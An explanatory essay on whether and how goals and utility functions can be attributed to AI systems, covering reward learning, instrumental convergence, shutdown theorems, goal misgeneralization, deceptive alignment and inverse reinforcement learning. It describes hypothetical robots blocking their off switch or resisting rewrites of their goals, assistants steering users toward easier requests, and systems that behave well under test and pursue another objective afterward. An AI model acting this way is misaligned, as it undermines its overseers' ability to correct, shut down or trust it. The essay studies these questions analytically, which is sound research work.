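It is harder to say how far the prediction extends. A trading program's choices might fit a preference for profit only until it meets an unfamiliar kind of market. Training may also reward the program for how it makes money, not just how much, so that its choices fit a utility function that gives weight to honest dealing. It would help to know how the program chooses its trades. A program that estimates the profit from each deal could keep doing so in the new market, while one that looks up its trades in a table might find no entry for that market.

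## Which reading arguments about misaligned goals need

Suppose a company tests three robots that carry parcels to loading docks. A green light marks the dock where each parcel should go, and all three robots make the same moves in every test.

- The planner stores a utility of 1 for a parcel at the lit dock and 0 for a parcel anywhere else. It predicts where each route would leave the parcel and takes the route with the highest expected utility.
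- The table robot has a long list of situations with a move for each. Its programmer copied the moves from the planner.
- The network robot learned by trial and error. Its developers adjusted millions of numerical weights until it delivered parcels reliably, and they don't know how it picks its moves.

A behaviorist can attribute the same utility function to all three robots, because "parcels at the lit dock are best" summarizes what each has done. If she is talking about choice dispositions, she is also claiming that the robots would make the same choices in situations nobody has tried, and she could easily be wrong about that. The planner and the table robot differ in the same way as the two holiday-booking programs, so a mentalist who is also a functionalist will say that the planner has something like a desire and the table robot doesn't. She can't judge the network robot without more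 evidence, because it might compute something like utilities or it might rely on a few hundred rules of thumb such as "turn toward green".

Arguments about misaligned goals often describe an agent like the planner, while developers mostly build systems like the network. Only some of these arguments apply to the network without any claim about its internal workings.

### Reward and goals

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the reward used to train a network doesn't establish what the network's goal is. Even if the developers gave the network a reward of 1 for each parcel at the lit dock, it may not want to deliver parcels there, and it may not want reward either. A reward function is a scoring rule that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. In the common methods Turner considers, the algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to a rewarded move, so that similar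 moves become more likely in similar situations.

In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in front of you, grab it". Unless the robot were already acting on a plan to get the button pressed, the presses would not strengthen such a plan.

In reply to the objection that training favors systems that want reward, because they should get the most of it, Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the target in a maze is also the only red object, a system that seeks red objects earns as much as one that wants reward. Evolution likewise selected for spreading one's genes, but few people make that their main aim.

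Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its behavior, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. But his reasons for not expecting such agents are about what training does inside a network, and they depend on what the network already contains. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked one possibility. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward before training with reward begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the later training can strengthen. He considers the question empirical.

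### Instrumental convergence

Some means are useful whatever a system's goal is. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, and used it to argue that building a superintelligent machine would by default end in catastrophe.

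Suppose the warehouse has an off switch that the robots can block. If the planner's model of the warehouse includes the switch, it will predict that a shutdown leaves the parcel undelivered, which has a utility of 0. So it blocks the switch, although nobody programmed it to value its own survival. The table robot does whatever its entry for that situation says, or nothing if there is no entry.

Even a planner may be harmless if its model of the world is too limited. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a theorem prover, which stops when it finds an answer or runs out of time. It has no preference for changing the conditions under which it stops, because it cannot represent the environment it runs in.

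A behaviorist can restate the argument without mentioning stored utilities. If a utility function over deliveries fits everything the robot would do, including near the switch, then the robot will block the switch whenever that leads to more deliveries. This is true but not much use as a prediction, because we would have to know what the robot does near the switch before we could know that the function fits there. We need a reason to expect the pattern in its other choices to extend to its choices near the switch.

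An inner state that evaluates outcomes would be such a reason, and a varied record of success might be another. If the network robot has found its way around fallen shelves, locked doors and parked forklifts that it never met in training, it will probably treat a person reaching for the switch as one more obstacle. So instrumental convergence doesn't strictly require an inner goal, but the less we know about the system's internals, the more our predictions depend on how similar the new situation is to the old ones.

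In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how much goals converge by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random and asking which choices instrumental rationality then favors. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that keep more options open for later.

An example shows where the first of these comes from. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and we draw the utility of each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single random number. It is therefore the best option only 7 times in 24, or about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for each certain option.

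The bias is real but small, and Gallow concludes that biases like these give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Most states seek power without trying to destroy every rival. Gallow writes about desires, but his calculations use only utilities and the rule of maximizing expected utility, so the results hold for any agent whose choices fit that rule, whatever produces those choices. The random draw is harder to justify, since developers train systems for particular tasks.

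Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their reason is roughly that an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to serve any goal it still has. They may be right about rationality, but that hardly affects what the planner will do. It rates every option by the utilities it stores now, including the option of letting someone rewrite them, and a rewritten planner would probably deliver fewer parcels. We can predict that it will resist the rewrite because we know how it works.

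### Theorems about power and shutdown

In 2021, Turner and several colleagues formalized part of the convergence argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They considered all the reward functions an agent might be optimal for and asked what the optimal policies have in common.

Suppose a robot can enter a storage bay, where it stays off for good, or a main hall, from which it can reach any of three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies beyond the hall. The optimal policy therefore avoids the bay for three quarters of these reward functions. If the hall led to 99 final states, the proportion would be 99 percent. The theorems extend this counting argument to a large class of environments in which one choice keeps more options open than another.

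The result applies to any robot that moves optimally, whether it looks up its moves in a table or works them out with a planner. It is harder to apply to a system that someone has trained. The proportion of 18 in 24 is the share of reward functions that make it optimal to avoid the bay. It doesn't measure how often training would produce a robot that avoids it. For that we would need to know that the robot's choices are close to optimal for some reward function over final states, and that training didn't favor one of the 6 orders in which the bay is best. Developers who want a robot they can switch off will be trying to favor those 6 orders.

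Turner himself has expressed doubts about the framework. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that maximizing an objective seems an unnatural frame for getting the properties people want from a transformative AI.

Thornley has proved three theorems about the related shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that pursues goals competently, shuts down when someone presses its off switch, and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to influence whether the switch is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

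Much of the trouble comes from completeness, which requires a robot either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them. If it prefers carrying on to shutting down, it has a reason to block the switch, and if it prefers shutting down, it has a reason to press it. Indifference removes both reasons, but a small improvement to either option brings one back. Suppose the robot is indifferent between shutting down after 3 deliveries and carrying on until it has made 10. It then prefers carrying on until it has made 11 to shutting down after 3, so one extra parcel gives it a reason to block the switch. Thornley's proposed agents avoid this by lacking a preference between the options instead of being indifferent, since an extra parcel on either side doesn't give them one.

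In his work on training such agents, Thornley defines preference by choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The shutdown argument works with this definition because its conditions and conclusion concern what the agent would choose. Some agents will fail the conditions. For example, a table robot might pick "carry on" whenever someone offers it the choice, but have no entries that involve blocking a switch. The theorems don't apply to that robot, and we would still have to find out whether they apply to the network robot.

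Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant expects a reward of 1 from an easy request and 0.2 from a hard one, and its utility is the sum of its rewards over all requests. It then gains by persuading its user to ask for easier things. Shutdown is the extreme case, because it ends all future reward. But the argument assumes that these rewards represent what the assistant values. If they are only the scores its developers used in training, Turner's point applies, and the assistant may not care about the total.

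### Two policies that agree in training

In the warehouse where the network robot learned its job, the lit dock was always on the east wall. Consider two policies it could have picked up:

| Policy | Light on the east wall, as in training | Light on the west wall |
|---|---|---|
| Take the parcel to the green light | Goes east | Goes west |
| Take the parcel to the east wall | Goes east | Goes east |

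If training included 1,000 deliveries, both policies earned a reward of 1,000. No training score can tell us which one the robot has.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent they had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still dodged obstacles skillfully, so it had kept its abilities but used them for something its developers hadn't intended. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people typically describe it as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one its developers intended.

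A behaviorist can reply that she can describe this without a learned utility function inside the robot. As with Ruth and Stan, dispositions include what an agent would do in untested situations. Robots with these two policies therefore had different preferences throughout training, but the developers hadn't found out which robot they had.

This is correct, so one can define goal misgeneralization without mentalism. But the developers wanted to know, before they moved the light, what the robot would do. They could observe only its behavior in training, which fits both dispositions, so they needed some idea of what was causing that behavior. If they had found that the robot's moves depended on a component of its network that detects green, and that disabling this component left the robot unable to find its way, they would have had good reason to expect it to go west.

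Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far observed behavior can take us, on the generous assumption that the system chooses optimally according to its own model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment goes with a good outcome and with good blood pressure. Now doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the good level. Here are two models of the world that the AI could have learned, with their predictions of good outcomes:

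| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

The two models match each other, and the data, perfectly for ordinary patients. They differ on what happens to patients after a drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI would prescribe B to patients on the second drug if it used the first model, and A if it used the other. An observer who has only watched it treat ordinary patients cannot rule out either choice.

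Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in a new situation of this kind. Roughly, ruling one out is easier when the new circumstances were already common in the data. The AI's goal is the same under both models, and only its beliefs differ. So even an observer who knew that the AI wants good outcomes couldn't predict its prescriptions.

One way to settle the matter is to supervise the AI while it treats some patients who take the second drug. A behaviorist will prefer this test, and it is sensible for most situations. But it doesn't help with situations that developers can't safely stage or that don't exist yet, which are the ones that arguments about advanced AI mostly concern.

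Still, a theory of what causes the robot's behavior doesn't have to be a theory of its goals. The developers might discover that the network steers by the position of the wall and ignores color, without finding anything in it that ranks outcomes. That discovery would be enough to predict that the robot will go east. So goal misgeneralization gives us a reason to study inner structure, but it doesn't show that the structure includes a utility function.

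Deceptive alignment does need something like a goal inside the system. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The planner would count, but the table robot would not, however good its moves are. Training might produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the one in the reward function. If that optimizer also understands that its developers will modify it if it does badly, it has a reason to do well in training so that it can pursue its own objective later, once nobody is likely to modify it.

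A behaviorist can also describe this outcome, in which the system behaves well under test and badly afterward. A table could have the same dispositions, with good moves for every situation that looks like a test and bad ones for the rest. But a table and a system with an objective call for different responses. Suppose the developers find 100 situations in which the robot misbehaves and correct every one. If the faults were separate entries in a table, there are now 100 fewer. If they came from a single objective, the corrections may leave it unchanged and teach the robot to recognize more kinds of test. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the second case, and their explanation of why a system would behave well under test also concerns that case. A network that represents neither an objective nor the prospect of modification might still fail after deployment, but not for the reason they gave.

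### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a position between the behaviorist and the mentalist. We take the intentional stance toward something when we predict its behavior by asking what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. Bellot and colleagues use the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so predicts its behavior well enough.

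Dennett takes talk of beliefs and desires seriously, as the mentalist does, but like the behaviorist he doesn't require a particular inner state behind each desire. He attributes beliefs and desires together, which avoids the problem of Sam and the wasabi. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that it allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

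On this view, the planner and the table robot have the same desires as long as the same description predicts both. Many people will find that hard to accept about the table robot. But the description has to keep working in new situations, and a table of reasonable size will soon have no entry for them, so in practice the intentional stance works best for systems whose behavior has a common source. The problem of the two docks remains, because "it wants to reach the light" and "it wants to reach the east wall" predict the training runs equally well.

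For language models, an earlier question is whether their behavior is stable enough to attribute goals to them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that these models represent the world, but leave open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

Coding agents are the best evidence that AI systems have desires and beliefs. These agents are language models that can run programs and edit files. They break a task into steps, write a plan, test their work and try something else when it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the state of the code.

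Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The user supplies the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its tendencies come from several sources, such as training and instructions, with no clear order of priority among them. The first two don't seem very serious, because an employee's goals at work also come largely from someone else, and a developer can give an agent a memory. The third matters more, because such a mix of tendencies may not form a set of desires.

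They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change what a model does. One response is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a chatbot wants to win at chess in one conversation and to write a good poem in another. The other is to look for a stable goal behind the variation, such as pleasing the user. Either could be right, but the first gives much less support to arguments about long-term misaligned goals. An agent that exists for a single conversation can do harm, but it cannot easily behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity, unless its many copies and successors share its aim.

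Goldstein and Levinstein think the issue will be easier to settle for representationalists, who hold that a belief or desire requires an inner representation with the right causal role. Researchers have far less evidence about these models' behavior than about people's, but they can inspect every number inside the models.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is one of several attempts to quantify these ideas. Building on Dennett, it counts a system as more strongly directed at a goal the better we can predict its behavior by assuming that it optimizes the corresponding utility function.

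In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. To avoid assuming that the mouse is perfect, they consider agents of every level of competence that want the cheese and are otherwise as random as possible. The one that predicts this mouse best also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. They score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and subtract the score for guessing at random:

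(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system that cannot affect whether it gets what it supposedly wants also scores 0. Rescaling the utility function does not change the score.

Because the measure uses only behavior, the planner and the table robot get the same score. Researchers using it also have to guard against Shah's trick of building a utility function out of a system's own moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so the researcher has to measure goal-directedness toward other variables, such as the location of the cheese.

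Even then, the goal that fits best may not be the one the developers set. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent earned the reward by reaching any square in a region. The optimal agent went to the nearest squares, so it looked more strongly directed at those squares than at the region. The score also applies only to the situations in which the researchers observed the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's mechanisms could handle both problems better, although they thought behavioral methods were more practical at the time.

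In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether being granted the legal rights to the cheese would count as success. They also point out that with two competing mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects of the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They argue that methods that look inside a system also face the question of how finely to describe a goal.

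This resembles Sen's problem with the polite guest, and it seems researchers can answer it the same way, by swapping the cheese for another food to test a description. The score depends on more than the mouse, but it can still be more or less useful.

A different weakness of such measures is that a system can fail because it lacks ability and not because it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved. Their measure is

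(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters on average, full use of a model's measuring ability would give 17, and the model actually builds 16.5. It scores 0.75 because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimeters over random choice. The researchers estimated what full use of a model's ability would give by testing each skill separately. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Telling them to try harder helped only somewhat. Because the measure takes the goal from the instructions, it can show that a model is not doing its best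 at a task, but not what else, if anything, the model is aiming at.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behavior and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with public weights, as it navigated grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. But when they left a key in a maze with no door to unlock, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

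They then trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually placed the model and its target within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a wrong picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the target, two causes that can't be told apart from behavior alone.

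One limit of this evidence is that the model's moves matched the best route in the real maze slightly more often than the best route in the reconstruction, 87 percent against 82. Another is that a network may not use all the information that can be found inside it. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues overwrote parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the target was somewhere else. Overwriting a single layer, at the places where their probe had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they overwrote all the layers at once, and then only at the words describing the maze or just before the model gave its answer. So they could read a map of the maze in the model, but they had not yet found the state that guides its moves.

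## Inferring a utility function from behavior in machine learning

Researchers who measure goal-directedness choose a goal and test how well it predicts a system's behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for the goal using a record of the behavior. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but it is unclear what formula could score how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Developers can instead record people scrambling eggs and look for a reward function that the people's policy maximizes.

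Inverse reinforcement learning infers a utility function from behavior, much as revealed preference theory does in economics. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) draws this comparison, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices use very similar mathematics. Researchers in both fields estimate a utility function, rather than just copying the behavior, because it can predict what people will do in new situations. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of how drivers would respond to a lower tax. Economists estimated drivers' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then calculated what those drivers would do under other rates. The largest published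 application in machine learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Ng and Russell's problem

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suppose that an agent moves between states by taking actions, and that we know how likely each action is to lead to each state. We also know the agent's policy and assume it is optimal. The task is to find a reward for each state that makes this policy optimal. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to states of higher expected value.

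Suppose a woman spends every hour in either a tea room or a coffee room, and can walk to either one when the hour is up. She always goes to the tea room. Let an hour there have reward x and an hour in the coffee room reward y. If she is in the tea room now, her total is

x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ).

If she is in the coffee room now, the total is y + γx/(1 − γ). The first total minus the second is x − y, so her policy is optimal exactly when x is at least y.

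Rewards of 3 for the tea room and 1 for the coffee room therefore fit, and so do rewards of 0 for both. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior in any environment, because every policy then earns zero and none does better than the observed one. Economists have the same problem with constant utility functions, which they exclude by assuming that shoppers always want something more. Ng and Russell instead suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method gives the tea room a reward of 1 and the coffee room −1. This is a reasonable way to choose among the reward functions that fit, but it makes the woman's preference for tea as strong as the scale allows, and her behavior doesn't show that her preference is that strong.

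A less obvious ambiguity comes from taking any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Whatever one step adds for the next state, the following step subtracts again. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(starting state), and the same policies remain optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it can be removed by observing an agent with the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

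People also don't always choose what is best for them. Many algorithms allow for this by assuming Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If tea's utility is 1 higher than coffee's and β is 1, a person chooses tea about 73 percent of the time. A difference of 2 with a β of 1/2 gives the same percentage. So does a difference of −1 with a β of −1, which describes someone who prefers coffee but tends to choose what she likes less. Researchers normally exclude negative values of β, but they can't justify this from the choices alone.

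### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer about someone without assuming anything about how rational she is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her reasoning, including her biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

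Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. To prove this, it is enough to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

In the smallest case, a woman chooses once between tea and coffee, and takes tea.

| Her planner | What she likes | What she drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink she likes more | Tea | Tea |
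| Picks the drink she likes less | Coffee | Tea |
| Picks tea out of habit | Neither | Tea |

A planner specifies which of the two drinks the woman takes if she likes tea, if she likes coffee and if she likes neither, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. Whatever she likes, exactly 4 of the 8 lead her to take tea. If we start by treating all combinations of planner and liking as equally probable, we therefore learn nothing about what she likes from watching her choose tea.

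Observing more of her choices can't distinguish between the three rows of the table, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations she will never face. By contrast, a new gamble could distinguish Ruth from Stan, and a new environment can remove some of the ambiguity in Ng and Russell's problem.

The difference matters once an AI assistant starts acting for her. Suppose she gets 1 from the drink she likes and −1 from the other. An assistant that brings tea to a coffee lover leaves her 2 worse off, the worst possible loss. If it tosses a coin, her average loss is 1, whichever drink she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Her behavior doesn't rule out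 any reward function, including that one.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them both. Since running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some useless pairs come very close to that limit:

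- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

The second is Shah's construction in a slightly different form.

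The pair that most people would consider correct is probably more complex, because it has to describe the woman's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of these people's planners would have to include its size for each good. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, the respondents disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

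Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a strange language in which the correct pair is a single character.

The result about opposite preferences doesn't rely on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair and add an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs again before it starts, the new pair produces the same policy and is only a few characters longer. So even if simplicity excluded the useless pairs, it would hardly distinguish a woman who likes tea from one who likes coffee and always acts against her preference. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but if the correct pair meets that requirement, the reversed pair does too.

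### Assumptions about the planner

The usual solution is to assume a planner. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms assume that people choose optimally, that they are Boltzmann rational, or that they give up some reward to keep their behavior varied. Real people are more complicated than any of these, and the errors don't always cancel out. Suppose the woman forgets every Friday that her favorite tea shop closes early. Random noise is a poor explanation for a mistake she makes every week, so the algorithm may conclude that she enjoys walking to a closed shop. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly criticize economists who take revealed preference too far, since someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

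Researchers can also estimate a person's planner from tasks where they think they know what she wants, such as winning at chess, and then assume that she reasons the same way elsewhere. Or they can ask her which drink she likes. But her answer is also an action produced by her policy, and a planner that reverses her preferences when she orders a drink could also reverse them when she answers. To learn anything from the answer, researchers have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own tastes.

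Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they are views about what counts as reasonable behavior and cannot be deduced from observation alone. People routinely make these assumptions when they judge each other's motives, and often make the same ones.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. She calls, which makes sense if she wants the money and trusts the odds, or if she wants to lose and trusts Bob's confidence. Now suppose we can read the program she follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance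 from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Her choice is the same in both cases, but we can tell from the program what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumes a variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nothing in a human brain is labeled, so we would first have to find out what its states represent.

Whether the extra assumptions are mentalist depends on what we take them to be about. For a strict behaviorist, the three rows of the table describe the same woman, since "she prefers tea" means only that she would choose it. The behaviorist can treat the optimal planner as part of the definition of preference, and then the theorem is not a problem. But by that definition, the woman prefers to walk to the closed shop on Fridays, and an assistant that serves her preferences should help her get there. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial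 Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, doubts that revealed preferences have the authority to decide what AI should do. He regards satisfying them as at best a weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy.

Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that if the goal is only for a robot to copy an expert, it doesn't matter whether the reward function matches the expert's real intentions, as long as it helps the robot imitate her.

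For a mentalist, one row is true, but even complete knowledge of someone's dispositions doesn't reveal which one. The theorem is therefore a problem for mentalists who accept only choices as evidence. Other mentalists can use psychology or brain research to support an assumption about the planner. The assumption is then an empirical hypothesis rather than a normative one.

Functionalists can also reject one of the rows. If a state reliably steers the woman toward tea, then by its causal role it is a liking for tea, and calling it a liking for coffee that works backward only changes the label. They would take the second row seriously only if there were some further sign, such as disappointment whenever the tea arrives. This argument removes the problem of opposite preferences in the simplest case, but it doesn't show whether the woman has a liking or just a habit. To find that out, we would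 have to know how her choices come about, as with the two booking programs.

### Values that don't fit a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is a reward function to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption is widespread in work on AI alignment and often wrong. Chatbot developers make it when they train models on people's ratings of answers. Many recommender systems rely on the cruder assumption that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

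One of their objections is that a reward function that depends only on the present state cannot express a preference about how events unfold over time, such as the wish for a book that people will read for a thousand years. We can sometimes fix this by adding to the description of the state. If a man likes to alternate between tea and coffee, for example, we can include yesterday's drink in today's state. But somebody has to know that yesterday's drink matters, and economists faced the same problem in the case of the polite guest.

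Incomplete preferences are harder to accommodate, because giving each option a single number always produces a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as giving each option a range of values. If the ranges for two careers overlap, for example, we could say the person ranks neither above the other.

Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as "cruel" or "generous". Suppose a shopper refuses a cheap shirt because the factory treats its workers cruelly. A reward function can record that she dislikes the shirt, but an assistant would have to understand what she means by cruelty to predict which other products she would refuse. This is a mentalist view, but the important inner states are the reasons behind a preference, like the taste for coffee and the wish to stay calm in Thoma's example.

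Defenders of utility functions can answer that a function may still represent the result of this reasoning, even if it leaves out the reasons. Such a function is often good enough for narrow tasks, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Choosing a route to work is plausibly such a case. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing any one person's preferences with standards of good assistance that the people affected would negotiate.

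### Whose preferences an AI agent follows

Two economists have recently applied revealed preference theory to AI systems themselves. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that chooses on a user's behalf and may have preferences of its own. He gives each option x a positive utility u(x) for the user and v(x) for the AI. With probability α, which he calls compliance, the AI chooses as the user would, and otherwise it chooses as it would with no user. The probability that it picks x from a menu S is then

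α × u(x)/(sum of u over S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/(sum of v over S).

Each half of the formula is a Luce rule: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its utility, so the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. A mixture of two Luce rules usually violates this property, and Suleymanov uses the violations to separate the two rules.

Here is his numerical example with drinks in place of letters. The user's utilities for tea, coffee and cocoa are 3, 2 and 1, the AI's are 1, 2 and 3, and α is 1/2.

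| Menu | User chooses | AI would choose alone | AI chooses for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, cocoa | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Tea, coffee | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |

An analyst in a laboratory sees the user's choices and the choices the AI makes for her, but never what the AI would choose alone. When cocoa is removed from the menu, the AI's odds of choosing tea over coffee change from 1:1 to 7:8, so its choices must reflect two sets of utilities. To find α, we can subtract α times the user's probabilities from the AI's and check whether the remaining odds are the same on both menus. With α = 1/4, they are 5:6 on one menu and 19:26 on the other. With α = 1/2, they are 1:2 on both. Suleymanov proves that when the AI's choices differ from the user's, only one value of α works, and gives a formula for it.

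If the choices don't differ, the AI may share the user's preferences, or it may have quite different ones and comply perfectly. The data cannot show which is true, but a small drop in compliance would be harmless if the AI shares the user's preferences and could be serious if it doesn't.

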